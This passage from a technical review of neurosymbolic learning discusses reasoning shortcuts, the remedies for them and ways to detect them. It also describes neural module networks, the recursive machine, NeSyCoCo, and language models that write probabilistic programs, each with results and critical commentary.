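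| Training task | DeepProbLog | Semantic Loss | Logic Tensor Networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sums, 16 pairs | 85.1 / 0.1 | 99.3 / 0.2 | 98.1 / 0.3 |
| Sums, 3 pairs | 68.1 / 0.0 | 99.5 / 0.0 | 67.4 / 0.0 |
| Products, 3 pairs | 100 / 37.6 | 100 / 76.1 | 98.1 / 78.1 |
| Sums and products, 3 pairs | 100 / 99.8 | 100 / 99.8 | 98.3 / 98.3 |

A concept score near zero is far worse than chance. The networks had learned to tell digits apart but mislabeled nearly all of them.

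These scores come from the tasks the systems trained on. To test reuse, Marconato, Bontempo and colleagues (2023), in *Neuro-Symbolic Continual Learning*, trained DeepProbLog on several tasks in sequence and then tested it on new combinations. In one experiment, it first learned four sums of even digits: 0 + 6 = 6, 4 + 6 = 10, 2 + 8 = 10 and 4 + 8 = 12. These are four equations with five unknowns, so the value the network assigns to the digit 6 determines the other four. Six assignments satisfy the equations with every value between 0 and 9, and five of them are wrong.

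Networks often misread a 4 as a 9, probably because the two look alike. Then 0 becomes 5, 2 becomes 7, 6 becomes 1 and 8 becomes 3, so every even digit is off by five. All four sums come out right because one digit in each is five too high and the other is five too low. The second task used only odd digits, which the network could learn correctly without correcting the first mistake. But any sum of an even digit and an odd one is now off by five, so 4 plus 1 comes out as 10.

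The researchers compared several ways of preventing a network from forgetting old tasks. DER++ stores some old examples and keeps training on them. COOL, the researchers' own method, also stores the concepts that the network reported for those examples and penalises it for changing them. In a second experiment, the system had to say whether two objects had the same colour, the same shape, both or neither, and each task introduced two new colours and two new shapes. The table gives percentages correct:

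| Task and method | Examples with concept labels | Answers | Concepts | Answers on new combinations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, DER++ | none | 36.3 | 23.6 | 3.7 |
| Digits, DER++ | 10% | 82.1 | 49.4 | 5.0 |
| Digits, COOL | none | 38.8 | 24.1 | 4.9 |
| Digits, COOL | 1% | 67.9 | 77.7 | 53.2 |
| Digits, COOL | 10% | 70.7 | 80.2 | 57.1 |
| Objects, DER++ | none | 85.5 | 11.1 | 23.2 |
| Objects, DER++ | 10% | 81.3 | 20.1 | 28.4 |
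| Objects, COOL | none | 70.7 | 8.5 | 25.6 |
| Objects, COOL | 1% | 83.2 | 85.9 | 91.1 |

DER++ with 10% of examples labelled has the highest accuracy on the digit tasks, but it gets only 5% of the new sums right. Its concept accuracy of 49.4% is about what a network would score if it read every odd digit correctly and every even digit wrongly.

COOL scored 91.1% for objects on a test where every new combination showed two objects that differed in both colour and shape, so a system that always answered "neither" would have scored 100%. COOL's score is still impressive because it also did well on the ordinary tests, where the answers vary. The scores near 25% make sense if the network had merged the ten colours into two and the ten shapes into two. Two different colours would then look different about half the time, as would two different shapes, so both would look different about a quarter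 of the time.

Without concept labels, COOL fails as badly as the others, so remembering old concepts helps only if the network learned them correctly. But the rules alone can be enough to learn the right concepts if they don't allow shortcuts. On a sequence of nine digit tasks without shortcuts, DeepProbLog got 84.5% of concepts right with COOL and no concept labels.

Shortcuts also occur outside toy problems. Marconato, Vergari and colleagues trained DeepProbLog to choose driving actions from real dashcam images, using 21 concepts such as obstacles and traffic lights. It scored 71.4 for actions and 39.4 for concepts.

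### Remedies and what they cost

The obvious remedy is to label the concepts themselves. In the driving experiment, this raised the concept score from 39.4 to 60.5 but lowered the action score to 68.2. Some of the labels were poor, especially for left turns, where many examples were missing labels for concepts that should have been marked as present.

Ruling out shortcuts can take many labels, because an unrestricted network could learn the labelled combinations and still get the others wrong. In the three-bit parity task, excluding every shortcut would require labelling all eight combinations. A network that reads each object separately needs far fewer labels, because what it learns about a digit in one pair applies in every other pair. In the task with four even sums, labelling any one even digit would in principle determine the other four. In practice, COOL needed about 30 labelled examples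 per digit task and 12 per object task.

Another remedy is to train on several tasks at once, so that a relabelling has to fit all their rules. Learning sums and products together raised DeepProbLog's concept score to 99.8, from 0.0 for sums alone and 37.6 for products alone. But in the survey's example with 4 + 5 and 3 + 2, also asking which digit is larger excludes only some shortcuts. The survey recommends adding products and says this leaves only the correct reading. That is wrong, because swapping the 4 and the 5 changes neither their sum nor their product. Asking for the sum, the product and the larger digit would leave only the correct reading. Each extra task also requires collecting more answers, and many real problems have no suitable second task available.

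Requiring the network to reconstruct its input needs no labels. It prevents the network from merging concepts, but not from swapping them. For three-bit parity, it reduces the 65,536 relabellings to 4! × 4! = 576. It did not help on the 16-pair sums, where DeepProbLog's concept score stayed at 0.1 and its answer score fell from 85.1 to 79.8. It also requires a second network to draw the images, which is hard for a street scene.

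On the same task, DeepProbLog also stayed at 0.1 with only concept labels, or with only a penalty that encourages a network to use all its concepts equally often. Using both raised it to 88.0, and adding reconstruction raised it to 96.2. No combination raised Semantic Loss above 61.5, probably because it predicts answers with a separate part of the network and so depends less on the concepts.

Prototypes require fewer labels. The designer supplies a few labelled examples of each concept, and the network classifies a new input by how close its internal vector is to the average for each concept. According to the survey, Andolfi and Giunchiglia showed in 2025 that one labelled example per concept can reduce the number of shortcuts as much as full labelling does, if the concepts form separate clusters. The survey reports that prototypes prevent all shortcuts on arithmetic and on simple scenes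 of shapes, but not on the driving task, where examples of a concept such as "obstacle" may have little in common.

### Reporting that a concept is uncertain

If a shortcut can't be removed, the system could at least report uncertainty about which meaning is right. In the car example, it would report high confidence about green lights, which the rule distinguishes, and low confidence about whether it has detected a pedestrian or a red light. Ordinary systems usually report high confidence about both.

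One reason is that most of them treat concepts as independent once the input is given, which makes the probabilities much easier to compute. In the two-bit task, if the image shows a 1 followed by a 0, a system that accounts for the inverted reading should give probability 0.5 to (1, 0) and 0.5 to (0, 1). Exactly one bit is on either way, so it would still give the right answer with probability 1. But a system with independent concepts can only express this uncertainty by giving each bit a 0.5 probability of being on. This puts 0.25 on (0, 0) and 0.25 on (1, 1), so the probability of the right answer drops to 0.5.

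More generally, if the system gives the inverted reading a probability *q* for each bit separately, the probability of the right answer is

$$P(\text{right}) = (1-q)^2 + q^2$$

This equals 1 only when *q* is 0 or 1. Training therefore penalises the system for being unsure and pushes it towards complete confidence in one reading, which may be the wrong one. The survey reports a proof by van Krieken and others (2025) that independence prevents systems from representing this kind of uncertainty for most rules.

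The advice to read objects separately conflicts somewhat with this, because it removes many shortcuts but also makes the concepts independent. A method called bears addresses this by training several networks, each with independent concepts, and rewarding them for finding different shortcuts. When their predictions are averaged, the concepts are no longer independent. Where the networks disagree about a concept, the system reports uncertainty. According to the survey, 5 to 10 networks are enough in practice. NeSyDM, a newer method, trains one network that fills in the concepts a few at a time, so that later ones can depend on earlier ones. Its concept accuracy in unfamiliar cases is at least as high as that of bears.

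Neither method corrects the concepts. But people who know which concepts are uncertain can better choose where to use a limited number of labels, and the survey reports that this works better than relying on an ordinary system's confidence.

### Checking a task in advance

Accuracy doesn't reveal shortcuts, so it would be useful to look for them before training. This is difficult because there are so many possible relabellings. Three bits have eight combinations, which can be relabelled in 8⁸ ways, or about 17 million, and the number grows enormously with each extra concept. The tool countrss estimates how many relabellings fit the rules, but it assumes that the network reads concepts separately, because the problem would otherwise be too large.

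Takemura, Inoue and Nishino (2026), in *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning*, proved that showing that no shortcut exists is coNP-complete, so no known method avoids exponential time in the worst case, although a shortcut is quick to verify once found. Counting shortcuts is #P-complete, like exact inference in DeepProbLog, and finding the smallest set of extra constraints that removes them is NP-hard. Their program searches for alternative readings and adds constraints until only the intended one is left, but it may add more than the minimum.

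If two values can trade places without breaking any rule, the task has a shortcut. Takemura and colleagues show that a task can also have shortcuts when no such swap is possible, so looking for these symmetries saves work but can miss some shortcuts. In rock, paper, scissors, for example, swapping the names of rock and paper gives the wrong winner when they meet. But calling rock "paper", paper "scissors" and scissors "rock" leaves the result of every game the same.

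Researchers also differ over which relabellings to count. Takemura and colleagues mostly consider one-to-one relabellings, while the survey also counts those that merge concepts. For three-bit parity, the first approach gives 576 and the second gives 65,536. Considering only one-to-one relabellings can miss the fact that a task has shortcuts, although Takemura and colleagues argue that it loses nothing if the question is only whether any exist. Suppose the only training case is a 0 followed by a 1, and the rule is that the second digit must be at least as large as the first. The correct reading is the only one-to-one reading that fits, but a network could also satisfy the rule by calling both digits 0. Their program can also search for merged concepts, and it should, because the survey describes merging as common in practice.

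All these checks require someone to list the true concepts and say which combinations occur in the data, which is easy for digits but much harder for street scenes. The checks also assume that the rules are known. If a system also learns its rules, it can combine wrong concepts with wrong rules and still give the right answers. According to the survey, even accurate concept labels may then leave the rules wrong.

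### Concepts from pretrained models

A large pretrained model might provide concepts that are already correct. Marconato and colleagues think this is plausible, because matching huge numbers of images with captions resembles two of the remedies, concept labels and training on many tasks. A model that confused red with round would match many images with the wrong captions.

The evidence is mixed. The survey cites 2025 work (Debole and others; Wüst and others) in which models trained on images and text failed to recognise some basic visual concepts. Newer models probably make fewer such mistakes. But recognising a concept when asked is different from using its name correctly within a task. Stein and others (2025) asked language models to produce both the concepts and a program for solving a problem, and found that some of the concepts didn't match the inputs even though the answers were highly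 accurate. Marconato and colleagues regard this as the prompting equivalent of a reasoning shortcut, though no fixed rule causes the ambiguity.

If a designer freezes the pretrained model, its concepts can't drift towards a shortcut during training, but any mistakes it already makes will remain. If training continues on answers alone, the same shortcuts still fit the data, and the only protection is that the model starts close to the correct concepts. Nobody has yet established how much protection that gives, and the existing theorems don't cover models that produce their own concepts and rules.

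## Assembling learned parts from a parse or a program

A DeepProbLog programmer writes one set of rules for a whole task. This doesn't work well for answering questions about pictures, because "What colour is the ball?" and "How many cubes are behind the ball?" require different computations, though both involve finding a ball. In *Deep Compositional Question Answering with Neural Module Networks*, Andreas, Rohrbach and colleagues (2015) therefore trained a small network, called a module, for each step of this kind and connected the modules differently for each question.

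### Neural module networks

Consider the question "Is there a red shape above a circle?" An ordinary grammatical parser works out which words depend on which. The system then drops words such as "there" and "a" and turns the rest into a layout:

```
measure[is](
  combine[and](
    attend[red],
    re-attend[above](attend[circle])))
```

An attend module takes the image and produces a heat map showing where something is. A re-attend module turns one map into another, and a combine module merges two. The outermost module gives the answer. It is a measure module for yes-or-no questions and a classify module for other questions, such as what colour something is.

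Suppose the picture is a 3 × 3 grid with a red square in the top middle cell and a green circle in the centre. The module attend[red] highlights the top middle cell, and attend[circle] highlights the centre. Then re-attend[above] moves the second highlight up to the top middle cell. The two highlights now overlap, so combine[and] keeps that cell and measure[is] outputs yes. If the red square were below the circle, the highlights wouldn't overlap and the output would be no.

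The names in square brackets are only labels. The training data contain only images, questions and answers, so they don't specify what attend[red] should look for. The module learns to find red things because the system uses it for every question about red things and for no others.

Andreas and colleagues tested this on 244 yes-or-no questions about simple arrangements of coloured shapes. The modules got 90.6% right, compared with 65.3% for a network without modules and 63.0% for always giving the more common answer. When the researchers removed all six-module questions from the training data, the system still got 89.7% of questions of that kind right. This is good evidence that the modules work in longer combinations than they were trained in, though only slightly longer ones.

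Modules did much worse on real photographs. Alone, they got 42.7% of questions right, while a network given only the question got 48.8%. Andreas and colleagues therefore combined the modules' answer with a prediction from a network that processes the whole question and can learn, for example, that bears are usually brown. The combination scored 54.8%, about one point above the best earlier system. The parser caused some of the errors. It reduced "are these people most likely experiencing a work day?" to be(people, likely), which omits "work day".

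### CLEVR and CLOSURE

CLEVR is a large collection of computer-generated questions about pictures of cubes, balls and cylinders. Each question comes with a program that expresses its meaning. *Inferring and Executing Programs for Visual Reasoning* (2017) reports that the parser failed on many CLEVR questions, so the system used a generic layout that did not reflect the question's structure. Later systems replaced the parser with a sequence-to-sequence network that translates questions into programs, and several kinds of model reached 97% to 99% accuracy on CLEVR.

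*CLOSURE* (Bahdanau, de Vries and colleagues, 2019) examined whether these models could handle familiar phrases in new kinds of question. A CLEVR question can identify an object by its position ("the cube left of the ball") or by a match ("the cube that is the same size as the ball"). But CLEVR never uses matching phrases in some kinds of question, such as those that compare two objects. CLOSURE adds matching phrases to these questions, using the same kind of pictures and only familiar words and operations.

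The table gives the percentage of correct answers for four systems. MAC is a neural network that doesn't use programs. In NS-VQA, a network writes a program that ordinary code executes. The last two columns are for module networks that received the correct program for each question, so their scores measure only how well the modules recombine.

| New type of question | MAC | NS-VQA | Original modules | New modules |
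|---|---|---|---|---|
| Match that contains a position | 99.0 | 98.3 | 98.1 | 98.5 |
| Position that contains a match | 76.8 | 97.3 | 79.3 | 98.7 |
| Comparison with a match | 65.3 | 96.1 | 90.7 | 98.5 |
| Comparison with a match and a position | 66.2 | 95.4 | 91.2 | 98.4 |
| Match "and" position | 63.7 | 33.3 | 64.9 | 86.3 |
| "Or" with a match | 75.2 | 69.5 | 44.8 | 91.5 |
| "Or" with a match and a position | 70.4 | 50.4 | 47.9 | 88.6 |

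Even with a correct program, the original modules from the 2017 system sometimes got fewer than half the answers right, which is surprising for a design meant for reuse. Bahdanau and colleagues suspected the cause was that these modules pass each other a large block of numbers instead of a simple heat map. A module can use a block that large to pass on information in a form that only its usual neighbours have learned to use, so its output may be useless to a module it has never been connected to.

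The researchers designed new modules that output a single vector and receive the image again at every step. These did about as well on most CLOSURE questions as on similar CLEVR ones. Further experiments suggested that reducing the output to a vector was the important change. In an earlier study by some of the same researchers, the original modules generalised perfectly to new pairs of objects in simpler questions, so it isn't clear how general the original problem is.

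NS-VQA's low scores on "and" and "or" questions come from its program-writing network, the same general kind of network that failed on SCAN. When the new modules relied on such a network, their score on "and" questions fell from 86.3% to 32.5%. Scores on these questions also had standard deviations of 17 to 28 points across training runs.

A few examples were often enough to fix the program writer. Bahdanau and colleagues added 36 examples of each new question type to the training data. NS-VQA then scored 100% on every type if the examples included programs. With only answers, it had to find the programs by trial and error. It still got almost everything right except the "and" questions, where it scored 51.2% because it had given the correct programs such a low probability that it never tried them. MAC, which doesn't use programs, rose to 93.0% on the "and" questions but only to about 80%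 on comparisons.

### The Neural-Symbolic Recursive Machine

Module networks need a parser or example programs. *Neural-Symbolic Recursive Machine for Systematic Generalization* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2022) describes a system that learns its symbols, grammar and meanings together, using only inputs and final answers.

Given a handwritten "2 + 3 × 9", a perception network first assigns a symbol to each image. The symbols are numbers with no built-in meaning. A neural parser then arranges them in a tree, with + at the top, 2 and × below it, and 3 and 9 below ×. The system runs a short program for each symbol, starting from the bottom of the tree, to get 27 and then 29.

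The system has to find these programs too. It builds them from a few basic operations: zero, adding one, subtracting one, testing for equality, "if", and recursion, which lets a program call itself. The program it learned for + is equivalent to

$$x + y = \begin{cases} x & \text{if } y = 0 \\ (x+1) + (y-1) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

so 3 + 2 becomes 4 + 1, then 5 + 0, then 5. The system learned to count before it learned addition and subtraction, and learned multiplication and division last, because their programs use the earlier ones.

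The training method, deduction-abduction, extends abductive learning from single digits to whole trees. When the system computes a wrong answer, it searches for a small change to the tree that would make the answer right. Suppose the system misreads 2 + 3 × 9 as 2 + 5 × 9 and gets 47 instead of 29. Starting from the top of the tree, the search works out that the product should have been 27, so the 5 should have been a 3. If the system had read every symbol correctly but computed (2 + 3) × 9 = 45, rearranging the tree would fix the error.

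The search can also change the value at a node without changing the symbols or the tree. In the misread example, this would falsely record that 2 + 45 is 29. But early in training, when + has no meaning yet, the system learns its meaning from such records, so the program search has to tolerate some false examples. Once the search finds a tree that gives the right answer, the system treats that tree as correct and trains perception, parsing and meaning on it separately.

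The system got 100% on all the SCAN tests, including new commands with "jump" and longer action sequences. It also got 100% on PCFG, a set of string-editing commands, both for new combinations of functions and for longer commands. The third benchmark, HINT, consists of handwritten arithmetic:

| Test expressions | Transformer | Recursive machine |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar, in new handwriting | 88.4% | 88.5% |
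| New, with familiar lengths and values | 86.0% | 86.2% |
| Longer | 62.5% | 67.1% |
| Larger values | 10.9% | 83.2% |
| Longer, with larger values | 19.0% | 58.2% |
| Average | 53.1% | 76.0% |

Nearly all the improvement is on expressions with larger values, where a recursive addition program works as well as it does on small values. Expressions that are longer but don't have larger values are still difficult. Some of the errors come from misreading the handwriting, since average accuracy rises to 90.1% when the system receives the symbols directly.

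The fourth test was English-to-French translation with an invented word. The training data repeated "I am daxy" and its translation 1,000 times, and the system then had to translate eight new combinations, such as "you are not daxy". It got 100%, while a transformer got 14.4%. Eight combinations are a very small sample of translation. Each program also gives only one output, so the system can't represent several good translations of the same sentence.

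Li and colleagues emphasise how little knowledge of each task they built in. That is fair compared with NeSS, an earlier hybrid. NeSS also scored 100% on SCAN, but it scored close to zero on PCFG and HINT because its designers had built its operations around tasks like SCAN. The recursive machine still makes the strong assumptions that every piece of the input corresponds to one symbol, that the symbols form a tree, and that a symbol's value depends only on the values directly below it. Given these assumptions, the machine interprets "jump twice" correctly because its program for "twice" repeats whatever is below it in the tree.

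The answers in SCAN, PCFG and HINT come from much the same process, so perfect scores show that the system can recover rules of this form when they exist. They are much weaker evidence about tasks with other kinds of rules. The researchers also prove that the system can represent any finite dataset, but the proof uses a program that lists every training example with its answer, which would fail on anything new. They trained the system afresh for each benchmark, so the results show that the method transfers between tasks, but not that the concepts do.

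### NeSyCoCo and unfamiliar words

A language model can write the program without being trained on pairs of questions and programs. *NeSyCoCo* (Kamali, Barezi and Kordjamshidi, 2025) gives a language model the question, its grammatical parse and a few examples. For "point to the blue square", the model writes a program that looks for an object x for which blue(x) and square(x) are true. "Blue" and "square" are predicates, properties that an object can have or lack. The model can use any English word as a predicate, so the designers don't need to list them beforehand.

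NeSyCoCo is based on an earlier system, LEFT, but uses one network for all predicates instead of training a separate network for each. The network takes the object's visual features and a vector for the predicate word, drawn from a standard collection in which words with similar uses have similar vectors. A network that has learned "large" may therefore also handle "huge".

The network scores each object from 0 to 1 on each predicate, such as "blue" or "square", and the system multiplies scores to represent "and". An object that scores 0.9 for blue and 0.8 for square gets 0.72, while a blue circle might get 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. LEFT instead takes the smaller of the two scores, and its scores have no fixed range, so a predicate whose scores tend to be low can determine the result by itself. With multiplication, training can correct both predicates at once.

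Kamali and colleagues tested NeSyCoCo on ReaSCAN, where it had to find the object that a command describes. Across seven kinds of new combination, it averaged 97.5%, compared with 92.3% for LEFT and 85.2% for the better of two purely neural systems. Most of the improvement over LEFT came from the new way of combining scores, which added about 4 points. Word vectors added 1 point, and giving the language model a parse added 0.2.

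A test called CoGenT was much harder. In its training pictures, cubes are always grey, blue, brown or yellow, and cylinders are always red, green, purple or cyan. The test pictures swap these colours. NeSyCoCo's accuracy fell from 99.6% to 78.8%, and that of MDETR, a purely neural system, fell from 99.7% to 76.2%. The explicit program gave almost no protection because the problem is in the concepts it uses. If the network learned to recognise cubes partly by their colour, a correct program containing cube(x) can still select the wrong objects. Uselis and colleagues found the same weakness in ordinary image classifiers.

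To test unfamiliar wording, the researchers replaced predicates in CLEVR programs with similar words that the system had never been trained on:

| Words replaced | LEFT | NeSyCoCo |
|---|---|---|
| One | 81.9% | 92.1% |
| Up to three | 64.8% | 81.2% |
| All on the list | 49.5% | 73.4% |

These scores are less impressive than they look, because LEFT gets about half the answers right in the hardest test even though it has no trained network for a new word and can only start from random settings. NeSyCoCo gets 99.7% with the original words, so it keeps only about half of the margin between LEFT's score and that figure.

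The system also handled some words far better than others. Its scores for "huge" correlated closely with its scores for "large" (0.97), but its scores for "ball" did not correlate with those for "sphere" (−0.02), and its scores for "box" barely correlated with those for "cube" (0.06). The results depend heavily on the word vectors. With vectors from another standard source, accuracy after replacing one word was 80.7%, slightly below LEFT's.

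The researchers changed the words in the programs but not in the questions, so this experiment doesn't test whether the language model would understand the new wording. Program writing can be a serious source of error. On a set of visual puzzles, LEFT got 92% right with correct programs and 75% with programs from a language model. Language models have improved a lot since then, so the gap would probably be smaller today.

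### Programs as visual concepts

A program can also represent a concept itself. In *Compositional diversity in visual concept learning*, Zhou, Feinman and Lake (2024) studied how people learn concepts for "alien figures" made of one to three odd geometric shapes joined along their sides. People saw between one and six figures with the same made-up name. In one experiment, they chose which of about ten other figures the name also applied to. In another, they built a new figure of the same kind.

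The examples usually fit several concepts. Three figures might all contain a particular shape, for instance, or all consist of two copies of the same shape. Zhou and colleagues wrote a small language for such concepts, in which each program produces the set of all figures that belong to a concept. A Bayesian model then searches for programs that fit the examples. Its prior favours short programs. If a concept h contains |h| figures, including all k examples, the likelihood is

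$$P(x_1, \dots, x_k \mid h) = \left(\frac{1}{|h|}\right)^k$$

For example, if three figures fit both a concept with 4 members and one with 40, their likelihood is 1/64 under the first and 1/64,000 under the second, which favours the narrower concept by a factor of 1,000. Similarly, three horses given as examples of "horse" are stronger evidence that the word means "all horses" than that it means "all animals".

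In the first experiment, the Bayesian model's predictions had an average correlation of 0.901 with people's judgements. Removing variables from the language, so that it could no longer express "two copies of any shape", lowered the correlation to 0.835. A model that compared figures using features from a standard image network reached only 0.577. The researchers had fitted the Bayesian model's settings to the same judgements, but they did the same for the weaker models. The fitted settings also showed that people nearly always assumed that rotation didn't matter, even when every example had the same orientation.

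The Bayesian model did less well at predicting the figures people built. When three examples showed a figure in three of its four possible orientations, people tended to build the fourth. The model treats each example as an independent random choice, so it gave the missing orientation no extra probability.

Zhou and colleagues then built a hybrid. A program sets the order of the steps, which are to choose an orientation, add a shape, decide where to attach it, and stop or continue. Neural networks make each choice based on the examples and the partly built figure. The 155 sets of human data were too few to train the networks, so the researchers also trained them on figures generated by the Bayesian model. They added artificial examples of two human habits that the Bayesian model had missed, one of which was completing patterns, and made these habits about as common as they were in people.

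On human figures held back from training, the hybrid's average log-likelihood was −4.444 and the Bayesian model's was −4.741, so the hybrid gave each figure about 35% more probability on average. Its success at completing patterns isn't strong evidence that it can discover such habits, because the researchers taught it to complete patterns using artificial examples. Without those examples, it still gave people's figures about 23% more probability than the Bayesian model did. The held-back trials used the same kinds of concept as the training trials, with different shapes, so this comparison doesn't show how the hybrid would handle a new kind of concept. The researchers didn't test the hybrid on classifying figures, so the Bayesian model remains the best match to people on that task.

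### Whether grounding is necessary and sufficient

In *Grounding vs. Compositionality*, Shahid and Rothe (2026) conclude that grounding, or linking symbols to inputs correctly, is necessary but not sufficient for a network to reason about new combinations. They tested this with images of number puzzles such as Sudoku. People who build hybrid systems often assume that grounding is sufficient.

The system extends Logic Tensor Networks, which use degrees of truth. It keeps a table of probabilities for which digit belongs in each cell. At each step, it adjusts the table to better satisfy the rules and shifts more probability toward particular digits. A small network determines when it stops. Training compares the table with the correct solution after each step. The "grounding-only" model maps the image to the solution in one step. The "reasoning-only" model works in steps but receives the correct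 symbols instead of an image.

The researchers tested three kinds of novelty, with these results for the two models that read images:

| New in the test | Grounding-only | Full system |
|---|---|---|
| Digits 5 to 9, after training on 0 to 4 | 4 of 50 puzzles | 31 of 50 puzzles |
| Arithmetic rules, after training only on "all different" | 22% | 52% |
| Hard puzzles, after training on easier ones | 4% | 36% |

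These differences are large, though the full system still failed on about half the puzzles overall. The tests also go beyond new combinations of familiar parts, since they introduce new concepts (digits that never appeared in training) and new rules (in the arithmetic puzzles).

Both models read the training digits with about 95% accuracy, so reading digits was not enough for the grounding-only model to solve new puzzles. But that model was also trained to produce solutions, so the comparison mainly shows that solving a puzzle in many supervised steps works better than solving it in one. It doesn't show that grounding is insufficient when the reasoning is supplied separately. An ordinary Sudoku program needs only the correct digits, as did DeepProbLog's rule for adding longer numbers.

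The evidence that grounding is necessary is weaker. It comes from the reasoning-only model, which solved on average eight fewer puzzles out of 50 than the full system. But the researchers gave this model the correct symbols, so it had perfect grounding without having to learn it. Its lower score suggests that learning to read and reason together can help, perhaps because, as Shahid and Rothe propose, uncertain readings make the reasoning more robust. To test whether grounding is necessary, they would have to damage it, for example by giving the reasoning part scrambled symbols, and see whether that part still solved the puzzles.

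One of their own results counts against a strict version of the claim. The full system named almost none of the digits from 5 to 9 correctly, yet it solved 31 of the 50 puzzles that used them. Shahid and Rothe explain that its internal vectors for a 7 and an 8 were still far apart, so it could distinguish them. That is enough for a rule that only requires all the digits in a row to differ, since the rule would work equally well if the digits were consistently renamed. Arithmetic puzzles with unfamiliar digits would be a much harder test, because a system must identify a 7 as a 7 to add it correctly.

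## Language models that write probabilistic models for new situations

A programmer can write down the rules of Sudoku in advance, but not every detail that might affect a boat race, such as a rower sleeping badly or using an old oar. Wong and colleagues therefore have a language model write a new probabilistic program for each situation. They call this design a Model Synthesis Architecture and propose it both as a way to build reasoning systems and as a hypothesis about how people think.

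Ideally, a reasoner would answer a question about a situation τ using everything it knows, K. This takes far too much computation, and most of what it knows is irrelevant anyway. The architecture picks out some relevant knowledge, K′, and builds a small model M from it:

$$P(A \mid \tau, K) \approx P(A \mid \tau, K') \approx P(A \mid M)$$

The language model selects the relevant knowledge, which it can do because its training text covered things like oars and bad nights' sleep. The probabilistic program it writes then does the inference, which keeps the answers to related questions consistent. Both steps are approximations, and neither is guaranteed to be good.

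### From a description to a program

The table shows the architecture's five stages for an invented description: "Sam had an injured shoulder and lost a tug-of-war match. How strong is Sam?"

| Stage | Result |
|---|---|
| Parse the text | Conditions: injured(sam), lost(sam). Query: strength(sam) |
| Retrieve background knowledge | Athletes vary in strength. They usually try hard. An injury weakens their pull. |
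| Draw a dependency graph | Pull depends on strength, effort and injury. Losing depends on pull. |
| Write the program | Code that defines strength, effort, injury, pull and losing |
| Infer | The probability that Sam is strong |

The parse comes first, so it contains placeholder functions, such as "injured", that the program has to define later.

The language model then writes the background knowledge and the conceptual dependency graph together. The graph lists each variable in the background text and the variables it depends on. It helps keep the program faithful to the text without adding new facts. For example, it makes it harder to write a formula for Sam's pull that leaves out the injury. Wong and colleagues included the graph because they found informally that programs matched the background text better with it. They expect better program writers to need it less.

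The design allows the system to generate several candidates at each stage and choose among them by score. In the experiments, nearly all the choosing happened at the background stage, where the language model wrote eight versions of the text and graph, scored them with the help of some examples, and kept the best. It wrote only one parse, so scoring parses had no effect. The system then accepted the first program that ran and produced answers. It never checked whether the program made the reported match results likely.

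The last stage uses rejection sampling. The computer runs the program many times, with new random choices each time, and discards every run that contradicts the description. The remaining runs are samples from the posterior.

### Strength, effort and injury

Suppose the program makes an athlete strong (pull 2) or weak (pull 1) with equal probability. The athlete gives full effort with probability 0.8 and otherwise half effort, which halves the pull. An injury cuts the pull by 30%, and Sam has to pull more than 1.5 to win.

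| Strength and effort | Probability | Pull if healthy | Pull if injured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong, full effort | 0.4 | 2.0 | 1.4 |
| Strong, half effort | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.7 |
| Weak, full effort | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.7 |
| Weak, half effort | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.35 |

A healthy Sam can win only by being strong and giving full effort. So about 600 of every 1,000 runs end in a loss, and Sam is strong in about 100 of those:

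$$P(\text{strong} \mid \text{loss}) = \frac{0.1}{0.1 + 0.4 + 0.1} = \frac{1}{6}$$

If Sam is injured, even a strong athlete giving full effort pulls only 1.4. Every run ends in a loss whether or not Sam is strong, so the probability that Sam is strong stays at 1/2.

The same runs also give other probabilities. If Sam is healthy, the loss lowers the probability that Sam made a full effort in that match from 0.8 to 2/3, and the probability that Sam wins a new match from 0.4 to about 0.13. If Sam was injured, the probability of winning once the shoulder has healed is still 0.4. These answers are consistent because they all come from the same program.

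### Three experiments with invented tournaments

Wong and colleagues compared the architecture with people on short stories about tug-of-war, canoe racing and biathlon. Each story gave the results of a few matches and came with eight questions. Three were about athletes' strength, three about their effort or shooting accuracy in a particular match, and two about who would win a new match. People answered each question by clicking five times on a scale, and could spread out their clicks to show uncertainty.

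| Experiment | Judges | Stories | Information about the sport |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 78 | 18 | A detailed account of how each factor varies and affects the result |
| 2 | 80 | 18 | A brief account that names the factors but leaves out the details |
| 3 | 20 | 9 | A brief account, plus a new detail about one athlete |

For the third experiment, the researchers asked another 20 people to write new details that would change their own predictions. For example, one athlete had taken an energy drink, and another was new to canoe racing. The researchers reduced 81 comments to nine, keeping those about a single athlete and dropping general ones such as rain. This made the test less open-ended than if they had used everything people mentioned.

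The architecture used the language model Llama-3.1-70B. It ran ten times on each story, and each run represented one participant with one program. In two baselines, the same language model answered the questions itself, either directly or after reasoning in words. The first two experiments also included programs the researchers wrote by hand for each sport. The third experiment couldn't include them because they had no variable for an energy drink.

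The researchers used two measures of similarity to people. R² measures how closely a system's average answers correlate with people's, and 1 is a perfect correlation. The Wasserstein distance compares whole distributions. It is how far, on average, the answers in one distribution would have to move to match the other. Suppose half of people's clicks are at 20 and half at 80, while a system puts all its answers at 50. The averages are equal, but the Wasserstein distance is 30 points.

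On both measures, the architecture was generally about as close to people as one random half of the participants was to the other. It usually matched people better than the two baselines did. Its advantage was clearer in canoe racing than in tug-of-war and largest in the third experiment, but in biathlon the baselines did about as well. Participants disagreed with each other a lot, which makes the agreement between halves an easier standard to reach, especially in the third experiment, where each half contained only ten people.

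The baselines tended to overreact to upsets. In one canoeing story, athlete A usually beat athlete C but lost to C once. People judged C weaker than average, but both baselines judged C particularly strong and expected C's team to win the next race. An explicit model can attribute the upset to a lack of effort. In the program for Sam, a healthy athlete who has won once must be strong, even after a later loss, because strong athletes sometimes don't try.

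It is hard to tell how much of the advantage comes from running a program. The architecture's prompts included worked examples from the other two sports, with handwritten programs, while the baselines received only the story and the instructions given to people. Wong and colleagues had deliberately given tug-of-war and canoe racing almost the same causal structure, so an example from one was a big hint for the other. Giving the same examples to the baseline that reasons in words would have made the comparison fairer.

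The experiments also measured similarity to human judgement rather than accuracy. The stories don't determine how strong the athletes are, and a system could match people partly by making the same mistakes.

Wong and colleagues did not test any reasoning models, which are language models trained to work through a problem at length before answering. They expected such models to outperform their baselines, but also to write better programs if used inside the architecture. *Humans and LLMs Diverge on Probabilistic Inferences* (2026) tested reasoning models on 210 inferences in English, each judged by at least 25 people. The models failed to match either the distribution of people's judgements or how much those judgements varied. This suggests that longer reasoning doesn't automatically make answers more human, but we can't tell from the study whether programs would do better.

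### Errors in the written programs

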